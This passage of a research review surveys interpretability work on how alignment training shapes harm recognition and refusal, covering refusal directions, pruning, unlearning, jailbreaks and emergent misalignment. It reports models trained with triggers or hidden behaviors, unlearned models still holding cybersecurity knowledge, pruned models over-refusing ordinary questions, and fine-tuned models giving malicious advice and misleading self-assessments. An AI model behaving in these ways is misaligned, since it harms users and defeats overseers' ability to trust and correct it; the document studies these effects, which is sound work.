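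| Tulu, removing (harmful requests) | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Meta, removing (harmful requests) | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Base, adding (harmless requests) | 1% | 59% | – |
| Tulu, adding (harmless requests) | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Meta, adding (harmless requests) | 0% | 100% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly. This is clearly true for Meta's model. It is less clear for Tulu, where adding the base direction led the model to refuse 85% of harmless requests. Removing the base direction from Tulu had no effect, but this is weak evidence against transfer, because Tulu still refused 79% of harmful requests when its own direction was removed.

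The low similarity between the directions may also have less to do with training than it seems. The team computed each direction as a difference of means. In Meta's model, that difference mixes harm with refusal, as it may in Arditi and colleagues' chat models. The base model refuses only 21% of harmful requests, so its difference must consist mostly of harm and wording. The two directions would therefore differ even if training had left the model's representation of harm unchanged and only connected it to refusal.

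This could also explain why a refusal direction from an aligned model works in a base model, as Kissane and colleagues found, while a direction from a base model often fails in an aligned one. The aligned model's direction has a large refusal component, which pushes the base model toward a response it can already give.

Another result from this comparison supports the view that alignment training reuses existing concepts. Removing Tulu's refusal direction from Meta's model reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%, and adding it raised refusals of harmless ones from 0% to 98%. Meta and the Tulu project trained the same base model separately, yet the two refusal directions are nearly interchangeable for causing refusal. Both kinds of training may have used something already in the base model. Their training data may also have contained similar refusals, since chatbot refusals tend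 to sound alike.

Du and colleagues found signs that alignment training keeps a model's old representations and adds some new ones that the base model can't use. When they copied hidden states that carried factual knowledge from a base model into its aligned version, the aligned model could nearly always use them, but copying in the other direction often failed. The two models still store facts in almost the same places. In the Llama family, maps of where each model stores knowledge correlated at 0.98 or higher.

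### Toxic features that stay in place

Alignment training can suppress a behavior without removing the parts of the network that produce it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Andrew Lee and colleagues located parts of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, that promote toxic words, then used preference optimization to make the model less toxic. The training left those parts in place but added small offsets throughout the network that kept the model from activating them.

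The way this works is easiest to see in a single neuron. A neuron responds to how far the hidden state h lies along its input direction k, and adds a fixed output vector v in proportion:

output = max(0, k · h) · v

Suppose v promotes swear words and k · h is 2 on some prompt. If earlier layers now shift h so that k · h drops by 3, to −1, the neuron adds nothing, although neither k nor v has changed. The neuron still works when activated, and Lee and colleagues restored the toxic behavior with a small edit.

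Yushi Yang and colleagues later revised this account. They found that reduced activity in toxic neurons explains only a minority of the drop in toxicity, and that most of it comes from small shifts across many other neurons, some of which counteract toxicity. Their revision doesn't change the conclusion that the toxic neurons remain. Neither result concerns recognition of harm, and neurons that produce swear words may have little to do with how a model judges a request.

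Other studies find that safety depends on a small part of the network. In *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), researchers restored over 90% of a model's safety performance by copying in the activations of about 5% of neurons from a safety-trained model. Many of these neurons also mattered for helpfulness, but with different patterns of activity. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* finds that the neurons that consistently matter for handling harmful queries make up under 1% of all parameters and are mostly in the attention layers. The overlap with helpfulness suggests reuse, since neurons that serve both purposes can't be new parts used only for safety. But activations copied from a safety-trained model reflect all of that model's earlier computations, so the experiment can't show where that model recognized the harm.

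### Features that only the chat model has

If training creates concepts, the most direct evidence would be features present in an aligned model and absent from its base model. Researchers look for these with a crosscoder, a program that learns one list of features from the hidden states of both models at once. Each feature *j* has a single strength fⱼ on a given text but a separate direction in each model, and together the features should approximately rebuild both hidden states:

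h(base) ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(base)  and  h(chat) ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(chat)

If a feature's direction in the base model shrinks to length zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Early work with crosscoders turned up many such features, which seemed to be concepts that chat training had introduced.

Most of the features that appeared to exist only in the chat model were artifacts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the usual way of training crosscoders penalizes long directions. If a feature matters a little in the base model and a lot in the chat model, the penalty can push its base direction to zero, which makes it look chat-only. The crosscoder may also label a concept chat-only even though it reconstructs that concept in the base model from a combination of other features.

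To detect both problems, the team took each chat-only feature and asked what multiple of it, β, best accounted for the hidden states of each model. The ratio

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

is near 0 if the feature belongs to the chat model alone and near 1 if it is equally present in both. By versions of this measure that separate the two problems, most of the 3,176 features that the older method called chat-only in Gemma 2 2B were also present in the base model. Anyone who had counted them as new concepts would have badly overestimated what training adds.

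A training method that keeps only the strongest features on each batch of text, instead of penalizing length, avoided most of these errors. It still found features specific to the chat model, and several concerned refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to stereotypes, and it activated strongly on a remark about disliking French people but not at all on a question about how to build a bomb. Others respond when a user states something false or asks about the model's own feelings.

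Minder and colleagues tested whether chat-specific features affect behavior by adding them to the base model's hidden states, then running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions for the first few words of a reply, while adding the less specific half closed only 6%. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found their refusal direction. Laubrock's swaps also worked at tokens that follow the text.

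Training seems to add something, and much of it is located where the model prepares its answer, as the new-connection hypothesis would suggest. But a feature that distinguishes stereotypes from bombs does more than trigger refusal, since it also sorts harms by kind to some extent.

This appears to conflict with Kissane's finding that Gemma 2 could refuse before chat training. The two results concern models of different sizes, and both may be right if the base model had a crude tendency to refuse and training added more specific triggers. But the triggers may not be new. Minder and colleagues say that a crosscoder doesn't show whether a feature was learned during chat training or is an old one that has started responding to different text. They also studied only the middle layers of small models.

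### Neurons keep their functions

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, avoid some of this difficulty by comparing neurons, which are the same parts of the network before and after fine-tuning. In work with Anthropic, they describe each neuron by what activates it and by what it contributes to the output. They include the output because a neuron can look incoherent from its inputs alone. For example, their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates on questions about a password cracker called John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it promotes the word "John".

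The researchers report that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining. They also had an AI auditor look for hidden behaviors that had been trained into a model. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports 174 audits with each set of tools. The auditor was right 40% of the time when it saw only the model's outputs, 61% when it could also steer along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75% when it had neuron readings as well. Knowing what neurons do would help much less if fine-tuning regularly gave them new functions.

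Researchers had trained the fine-tuned models in this comparison to misbehave in particular ways, for instance only when a trigger appears. Training on a narrow set of examples leaves unusually strong traces in a model's hidden states, so these models may be a poor guide to the effects of broad alignment training. The finding that they reused existing neurons makes it more likely that safety training does the same, but doesn't show that it does.

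The same study used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity to test unlearning, which is training meant to erase dangerous knowledge. When they had to pick a letter, some unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer. By that measure, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

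According to 新智元, the unlearning methods hid the knowledge in two ways. Some disrupted the model's computation whenever the text was about cybersecurity. Others suppressed the answer near the output, after it had formed in the middle layers. Two of the methods shifted the hidden states in one consistent direction, and removing that direction raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. A model can therefore seem to have forgotten on both tests and still have the knowledge. In some models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons made suppressed answers rank first again.

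This knowledge, like Lee's toxic neurons, survived training meant to stop its use. Developers who want a model to refuse have less reason to remove knowledge, so concepts of harm should survive ordinary alignment training at least as well.

### When is a concept new?

Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a case that fits none of the three hypotheses neatly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that fine-tuning seems to build a general feature for harmful requests out of features for specific kinds of harm, which the model had learned in pretraining. If the specific features have strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, the general one is something like

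g = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + a₃s₃ + …

where the *a*'s are weights that fine-tuning sets. Every ingredient is old and the sum is new. One can call this a new concept, since the model now treats forging a prescription and building a bomb as instances of one thing. One can also call it a set of new connections from old concepts to a common point.

High probe scores on a base model are weak evidence that it has a general concept of harm. A probe is a weighted sum of the model's activations. If the model represents bomb-making, forgery and poisoning separately, a probe trained on all three will learn suitable weights and produce a single harmfulness direction, even if the model never adds the parts together. High scores therefore rule out the idea that alignment training teaches the model from scratch which requests are harmful, but training could still create the general concept. To establish that the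 concept exists before alignment training, researchers would have to show that later layers of the base model respond to the sum.

A related weakness of the earlier formula is that doubling *s* and doubling *w* have the same effect on refusals, so behavior can't show whether training made harm register more strongly or made the model react more strongly to it. Examining the model's internals helps only if researchers agree on where the concept ends and the response begins. Minder and colleagues found that features shared by both models tend to be larger in the chat model, which could be a stronger representation of the concept or the first step of a stronger response. Rotations like the one in Gemma-3, or the shift in Olmo 3 during supervised fine-tuning, are no easier to classify, because a rotated direction may carry the same information in a new position or may have gained new information.

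Even so, the evidence does not support the three hypotheses equally. The claim that base models can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones is probably false. Studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 2B support a weaker version, that training builds general or more fine-grained features out of what the base model knows. But neither study can rule out that these features existed before training and only behave differently now.

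Whether alignment training creates new connections or strengthens existing ones seems to vary with the model. The base versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 already had a working link between recognizing harm and refusing, and removing it stopped the refusals. Alignment training seems to have changed LLaMA 1 more, although its base version also refused some requests. LLaMA 1 had seen no ChatGPT text, so chatbot refusals in the newer models' pretraining data may account for much of the difference. Training two base models that differ only in whether their data includes chatbot conversations would show how much.

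## Can a model lose the ability to produce harm and still recognize it?

Researchers can test whether a model's abilities depend on one another by damaging the model and seeing what it can still do. If the damaged model can no longer write malware but can still explain why malware is dangerous, the two abilities must rely on at least partly different weights. Comparing a base model with its aligned version can't establish this, because it shows only what training changed.

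### What damage can show

Since the 1800s, neurologists have treated brain damage that impairs one ability but largely spares another as evidence that the two are separate. Paul Broca's patients understood speech but could barely produce it, while Carl Wernicke's patients spoke fluently but understood little. The two groups had damage in different parts of the brain.

The evidence that speaking and understanding are separate depends on both Broca's and Wernicke's patients. Broca's patients have more trouble speaking than understanding, but damage to a single shared system could cause that if speaking is harder. This explanation doesn't fit Wernicke's patients, who lose understanding but can still speak. Researchers call such a pair of opposite cases a double dissociation.

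*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* includes a short proof of the principle. Suppose a single process of strength *p* drives both speaking and understanding, and more *p* never makes either one worse. If Ann speaks worse than Ben, she must have less *p*. If she also understands better than Ben, she must have more *p*, which is a contradiction. The assumption that more *p* never makes an ability worse is a problem when one of the abilities is refusing.

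The proof rules out a single shared process, but it does not establish separate modules. According to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, the classical view is that double dissociations are valid evidence only if the mind is modular, which critics dispute. *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that they can also emerge in networks that distribute processing across many connections, and language models are networks of this kind.

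Damage to a model is also a poor guide to damage in a brain. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found the same symptoms in both, but in very different combinations. Some cases still resemble brain damage. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), a Llama 2 chat model with 101 disabled attention heads could no longer tell the story of Cinderella but still answered "yes" when asked if it knew the story. That answer is weak evidence of knowledge unless the model also answers "no" when "no" is correct.

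### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

In an early study of this kind, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that Llama 2's chat models need for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. Pruning these weights (setting them to zero), about 3% of the total, raised the share of harmful requests that the models did not refuse from 0 to over 90%, with little effect on ordinary tests. Freezing the same weights during later fine-tuning protected the models only against small changes, so fine-tuning can probably bypass them by changing other weights.

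Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, adapted the method to look for weights that produce harmful answers. They had a jailbroken copy of each model answer 412 harmful requests. For each answer they computed the loss, which is higher the less likely the model is to write that answer:

L = −log p(answer | request)

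They then scored every weight *w* by multiplying its value by the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases:

score = w · ∂L/∂w

Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly the negative of this score. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2. The score is 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1, so zeroing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1. That multiplies the probability of the harmful answer by e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, which means the weight had made the harmful answer more likely.

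If the gradient were +0.2, the score would be +0.1, and zeroing the weight would make the harmful answer about 11% more likely. Wei and colleagues ignored the sign, which gives weights with scores of +0.1 and −0.1 the same importance. Orgad and colleagues kept it because they wanted to remove only the weights that help produce the harmful answer.

A weight that helps a model write about forging checks may also help it write about baking bread. The team therefore scored the weights again on 412 ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and spared any weight that ranked high on them. They pruned what was left, roughly 40,000 of the model's 8 billion weights, or about 0.0005%.

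The score is only an estimate. It treats each weight separately and assumes the loss changes at a constant rate as the weight shrinks to zero, so the team had to prune the weights and test the result.

### What the pruned models could no longer write

Orgad and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how willingly and specifically it helped with a harmful request. To get past refusals, the team used jailbreaks, including one that writes the start of the model's reply. Under that jailbreak, pruning cut the average score from 0.55 to 0.04 for Llama and from 0.17 to 0.00 for Qwen2.5 14B.

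Most other jailbreaks gave similar results. Pruning was least effective against an attack that fills the prompt with examples of harmful exchanges. With 256 examples, pruning lowered Llama's score only from 0.43 to 0.24, and with 16 examples it didn't lower the score at all. The same attack had almost no effect on the pruned Qwen models.

Pruning an equal number of randomly chosen weights of similar size changed almost nothing, so the choice of weights matters. The team also tried to remove factual knowledge by the same method, using trivia questions. Harmful writing declined at roughly the same rate as trivia accuracy, so the method can't remove every ability without affecting others.

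The weights also supported more than one kind of harm. When the team pruned weights that support writing malware, models produced less hate speech, fewer instructions for physical harm and less adult content. The team excluded requests that fell into both the pruned and the tested category, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. This result is better evidence that different harms share a mechanism than overlap between their sets of weights, because it shows that the shared weights affect behavior.

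Some of the reduction in harmful answers came from pruned models writing incoherent text. When asked about poisoning someone, a pruned model under the strongest jailbreak might repeat one letter over and over. Such a model has lost the ability to write a useful harmful answer, but it doesn't give a better answer instead.

### What the pruned models could still recognize

To test recognition, the team showed the models a mix of harmful requests and harmless counterparts and asked whether each was harmful. The models also had to explain what made the harmful requests harmful, and another model graded their explanations from 1 to 5.

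| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after | Qwen2.5 14B before | Qwen2.5 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

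After pruning, both models could still recognize most harm when asked, and both explained it fairly well. But detection did weaken. Before pruning, Llama called harmful requests harmful 97 percentage points more often than it did harmless ones, and afterward the gap was 68 points. In Qwen, the gap fell from 99 points to 82. Orgad and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe detection as almost fully preserved.

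Llama's new errors were all false alarms, so it may have become more likely to label any request harmful without getting worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe's AUROC on the pruned model's hidden states could settle this, but yes-or-no answers can't.

The models also gave these answers only when the researchers wrote the start of each reply. Without that start, pruned Llama refused every request to explain a harm, up from half before pruning, and pruned Qwen refused 99%, up from 1%. Qwen also declined to answer 91% of the yes-or-no questions. For the explanations, the researchers supplied the first ten tokens of a suitable response, which may also have helped the models with the content.

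This overcaution spread to harmless subjects. Llama refused 2% of ordinary questions about personal finance before pruning and 70% afterward. The Qwen models usually answered, but the smaller one apologized first 73% of the time. General ability declined a little. Trivia accuracy fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the smaller Qwen, and scores on reasoning tests fell by four or five points. Llama also got worse at following instructions. Pruning the next-ranked weights instead damaged this ability more and reduced harmful answers less.

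### Is it a double dissociation?

Orgad and colleagues also pruned weights that support refusal. Llama's refusal rate dropped from 85% to between 6% and 11%, depending on the method, and it wrote harmful answers without a jailbreak. Pruning different weights can therefore suppress either harmful writing or refusal while sparing the other, which the team calls a double dissociation.

The proof about Ann and Ben doesn't apply here, because refusing and complying are opposites, so a single process could control both. For example, a model might have one level of caution that makes it refuse more and comply less as it rises. Pruning that raised this level would reduce harmful answers and leave refusals in place, while pruning that lowered it would do the reverse.

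A better test is whether the pruned model can write harmful answers once refusal is also removed. The team ran this test and also started the models' replies for them. On requests resembling those used to choose which weights to prune, the best settings still cut harmfulness scores by 92–97%. On a separate set of requests, with the settings from the main experiments, Llama's score fell only by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35. The smaller Qwen model scored 0.13 after pruning, and the larger one scored 0.46. Pruning therefore impairs the ability to write harmful answers, so caution can't be the whole explanation. But Llama kept much of that ability.

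Showing a double dissociation between producing harm and recognizing it would require a model that can still write harmful answers but can't identify harm. Pruning Llama's weights for detection did not produce such a model, because it also damaged trivia answers and coherence. In Qwen, pruning made the model answer "no" to every question about whether a request was harmful. It still refused 81% of harmful requests and explained harms well, which suggests that pruning had impaired its ability to answer "yes" more than its ability to recognize harm.

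Most of the evidence that models can produce harm and recognize it separately comes from models that lost the ability to produce it but could still recognize it. Recognition may have survived only because answering a yes-or-no question is easier than writing malware. The explanations are a good reply to this objection, because they also require several coherent sentences about the same dangerous subject, and the pruned models could still write them.

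Pruning refusal did more damage to recognition. With the lighter pruning method, Qwen still called 63% of harmful requests harmful. With the more aggressive method, which removes about 2,600 times as many weights, it called only 18% of them harmful. When asked why a request to pirate software was harmful, the more heavily pruned model replied that "pirate software" was ambiguous and might mean games about pirates. Reblitz-Richardson, by contrast, found that removing Olmo 3's refusal direction barely affected its moral judgments. These results come from different models and different kinds of edits. Pruning a weight can damage anything else that weight does, while removing a direction is often more selective.

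### Necessary weights, not a harm module

Pruning shows that the models need these weights to write harmful answers in the usual way. It doesn't show that the weights are enough on their own to produce those answers, or that they store any information about harm.

The weights behind harmful writing are few but widely scattered, which is another reason to doubt that they form a compact module. Orgad and colleagues searched for the shortest run of consecutive layers in which pruning works as well as it does across the whole model. For refusal, five to seven layers (11–16% of each model) were enough. For harmful writing, Llama required a run of 16 of its 32 layers, and in the Qwen models no run of half the layers was enough. Refusal is more concentrated and so easier to disable at a single point, which helps explain why jailbreaks succeed so often.

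### How alignment training makes harmful writing separable

Orgad and colleagues found that when refusal is disabled in an aligned model, harmful writing is often much easier to separate from ordinary abilities than it was before alignment training. This suggests that alignment training does more than link refusal to an existing ability to recognize harm. If that were all it did, disabling refusal should return the model to something like its base state, where the two are harder to separate.

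The researchers measured how far pruning could reduce harmful answers without lowering trivia accuracy by more than ten percentage points. When they wrote the beginning of the models' replies, pruning reduced harmful answers by 57% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and by 95% in the aligned version. The reduction was at least 95% even in the base Qwen models, but those models also refused 40–48% of harmful requests, probably because their pretraining data contained refusals.

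The Olmo 3 checkpoints show when the change happens:

| Olmo 3 checkpoint | Reduction with the reply started | Reduction with refusal also removed |
|---|---|---|
| Base, early checkpoint | 47.1% | – |
| Base, end of pretraining | 77.6% | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After preference optimization | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning works mainly by making the model refuse, and most of the benefit disappears when the model stops refusing. After preference optimization, pruning also makes the model worse at writing harmful answers. Before pruning, the checkpoints gave about equally harmful answers under the stronger jailbreak, with harmfulness scores of 0.60 to 0.64, so the later checkpoints were not simply less harmful to begin with.

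This complicates the view that alignment training only makes connections, since part of how the model writes harmful text has changed too. That change doesn't mean the model has a new concept of harm. Maruyama and Pace found that Olmo 3's harmfulness direction moved most during supervised fine-tuning and hardly at all during preference optimization. Preference optimization may therefore have reorganized how the model produces harm while leaving its recognition of harm mostly unchanged.

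Refusal still accounts for part of the pattern. Across models and settings, larger reductions in harmful answers went with larger increases in refusal after pruning, with a correlation of 0.656, or about 43% of the variation. In the chat version of Mistral 7B, whose training included no explicit safety stage, measured separability fell from 90% to 40% when the team removed refusal.

The Olmo 3 checkpoints also come in a fixed order, each with more training than the last. The effect might come from preference optimization specifically, or any further training on refusals might produce it. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled training experiment could distinguish these explanations.

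Harmful writing was also easier to separate from ordinary ability in larger models. In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, the team could not separate the two. With 7 billion they could, but with a noticeable loss of ordinary ability, and with 14 or 32 billion the loss was small.

### Pruning against emergent misalignment

If a model uses shared weights to produce different kinds of harm, training it to do one kind might strengthen the others. Orgad and colleagues propose this as an explanation of emergent misalignment, the broad bad behavior that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

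They tested the idea with bad medical advice, reckless advice about extreme sports and risky financial advice. For each subject, they used 1,000 examples to choose which weights to prune and 5,000 others for fine-tuning. They then asked the models open-ended questions and counted answers that were coherent but harmful and unrelated to the training subject. When told that the user was bored, one fine-tuned Qwen model suggested street racing at night, while the pruned version recommended daydreaming about big life changes.

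Pruning before fine-tuning substantially reduced such answers, and in most cases it worked about as well when the pruned weights came from a different subject. Random pruning had no such effect. The pruned models still learned from fine-tuning. On the subject they were trained on, they gave advice as bad as unpruned models did, but the bad behavior spread less beyond it.

However, when the team pruned the weights for answering harmful requests, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. If a single set of weights supported all harmful output, this pruning should have worked too. Helping a user commit fraud and volunteering bad advice to someone who is bored seem to depend on partly different weights, even though each kind of behavior uses some of the same weights across subjects.

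### Losing the ability and keeping the knowledge

Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned models on just 30 harmful examples, and much of the models' harmful output returned. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model about fraud, malware and drugs, so most of that knowledge must have survived the pruning.

Fine-tuning only partly restored the pruned models' ability to produce harm. The team had another model rate how useful each answer would be to a criminal, from 1 to 10. Unpruned models had a median rating of 9 after the same fine-tuning, while pruned ones gave many more answers rated 4 or below. Asked to design a tool for posting fake reviews, pruned Llama gave only a name and a one-sentence description, while the unpruned model wrote a full specification. The automatic grader gave the two answers similar scores, 0.81 and 0.95, so graders of this kind can overstate how much ability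 has returned.

Orgad and colleagues relate their results to a dispute about knowing how and knowing that. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, is not a matter of knowing facts about it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that it is. In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found that people with amnesia could learn to read mirror-reversed words about as well as other people, despite remembering little of what they had read. They seemed to gain the skill without the matching facts. The pruned models look like the opposite case, since they can say what is wrong with malware but can no longer write it.

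The comparison is helpful but loose. Explaining a danger is itself a skill, so pruning may have separated two kinds of knowing how. Losing an ability also doesn't always mean losing the knowledge behind it. In Stanley and Williamson's example, a pianist who loses both arms still knows how to play. The pruned models' quick recovery after 30 examples suggests that they too kept the knowledge when they lost the ability.

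Losing an ability is also different from acquiring a disposition to avoid using it. A pickpocket with broken hands has stopped stealing but may be no more honest than before. Pruned models refuse more often, but this does not necessarily show a change of character, because Llama also began refusing ordinary questions about money. Its refusals had become more sensitive to the subject of a request without tracking its harmfulness any better.

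## What happens to recognition when further training makes a model harmful?

Pruning can remove much of a model's ability to write harmful text while leaving its recognition of harm largely intact. Fine-tuning can instead make a model more harmful. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the internal harmfulness signal hardly changed, but those models still produce harmful text only when a user asks for it. Other fine-tuned models give harmful answers to innocent questions. A model that recommends murder to an unhappy spouse may have lost its ability to recognize harm, or only its disposition to avoid it.

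### From insecure code to bad advice about everything

The best-known case comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a 2026 *Nature* article by Betley, Warncke and colleagues that builds on their 2025 discovery. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

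To measure misalignment, the team asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score each answer for harm and coherence. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. The rate for GPT-4.1, a newer model, was about 50% after fine-tuning.

Secure code had no such effect. Neither did the same insecure code when the users in the training examples asked for it, for instance for educational purposes. The team's hypothesis is that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code. If so, the model was using some distinction between sabotaging users and doing what they ask, since otherwise both sets of examples should have taught it the same thing. (The requests in the two sets also differ in wording, so the model may have tied its bad behavior to one kind of request.)

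The fine-tuned models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models that the team trained to comply with such requests helped when asked but did not become malicious in general. So a model can refuse to help with a crime, yet suggest one to a user who says they are bored. This fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that pruning the weights for answering harmful requests did little against emergent misalignment.

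### A character the model already knew

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained a program on text from the model's pretraining data to find features, and compared how active each feature was before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

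The strongest of the ten features, called "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. It also responds to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of terrible advice.

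Suppose a model is trained to give wrong advice about car repairs. It could learn false claims about brakes, batteries and tires one at a time, or it could strengthen a single feature for characters who give bad advice, which makes all the training answers more likely at once. The second way is quicker, but such characters also have views about crime, money and women, so the model becomes more likely to express those views too.

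On this account, a model can become harmful without forgetting anything about harm. A novelist has to know what is cruel to write a convincing villain, and a model playing a villain presumably draws on similar knowledge. But using that knowledge to produce harm doesn't guarantee that the model will label harm correctly when asked.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened those for refusing, responding to a crisis, speaking with empathy and being an assistant. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one jailbreak-persona feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

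Strengthening some of the features that fine-tuning had weakened made misaligned models behave better, so fine-tuning had not destroyed those features. Most of them concern how an assistant responds, though a feature for crises may also help the model notice a crisis.

Good behavior also returns quickly with retraining. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps, and the share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. With the same amount of training on correct health advice, it fell to 0.5%. About a hundred examples of secure code can't teach a model why hiring a hitman is wrong, so the model must have kept whatever it needed to behave well.

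### Did the model only lose its safety training?

A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning on bad examples wears away alignment training and exposes the base model underneath. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the probabilities that three versions of a Qwen model assign to a harmful answer about what they want. The aligned version gave the answer a very low probability, while the base and misaligned versions both gave it a much higher one. This suggests that fine-tuning removed a restraint without teaching the model anything new.

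Losing safety training can't fully explain the misalignment, because models that never had safety training also become misaligned. Wang and colleagues saw this in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse, and Betley and colleagues saw it in a base model. The base model replied to every question with code, so they put their questions inside the code of a web app and examined what the model filled in. It gave many more misaligned answers after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. The exact rates are uncertain because an answer such as a script that displays "join my cult" is both insecure code and a malicious reply.

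The continued refusals are also evidence that the safety training didn't simply wear off. Fine-tuning on bad examples probably weakens restraints, but it also strengthens a particular kind of character, and a base model can take on that character too.

### Models that call themselves misaligned

If a misaligned model still recognizes harm, it might recognize that its own behavior is harmful. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then tried to reverse the misalignment by training on correct answers or secure code. Including the three originals, the study covered 15 models. The originals, which the study calls "base" models, are ordinary GPT-4.1 models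 that had already had alignment training.

The team scored each model from 0 to 1 on harmfulness, intentions and self-assessment. The harmfulness score was based on the worst of ten replies to each of 320 provocative prompts. For intentions, the models chose between harmful and harmless actions in hypothetical situations. For self-assessment, they said whether they were aligned or misaligned, in four formats. The original models scored close to 0 on all three.

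| Average over three model sizes | Harmfulness | Harmful intentions | Self-assessed misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Across the 15 models, harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.90 with harmful intentions and 0.79 with self-assessment. No model saw examples of its own behavior before it answered, so the ratings must come from something the training changed.

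After the corrective trivia training, models described themselves as nearly harmless and chose harmless actions, but their average harmfulness score was still 0.43. This was slightly worse than the score of the misaligned code models, which rated themselves much more harshly. Most of the remaining harm came from the mini and nano versions, so a good self-report after the corrective training would have been misleading for these smaller models.

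A second study found models whose self-reports were wrong from the start. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples. They showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more.

Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports picked the misaligned AI 96–100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice picked the aligned one every time. Yet when asked each question ten times, these last three gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of questions, respectively. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, though less sharply.

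### Does a confession show recognition?

A model that calls itself misaligned may have detected something about itself, or it may just be playing a character. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model that has taken on a malicious character can answer questions about itself as that character would, without any access to its internal states. Vaugrante and colleagues also acknowledge that describing itself as misaligned may be another behavior a model learns in fine-tuning.

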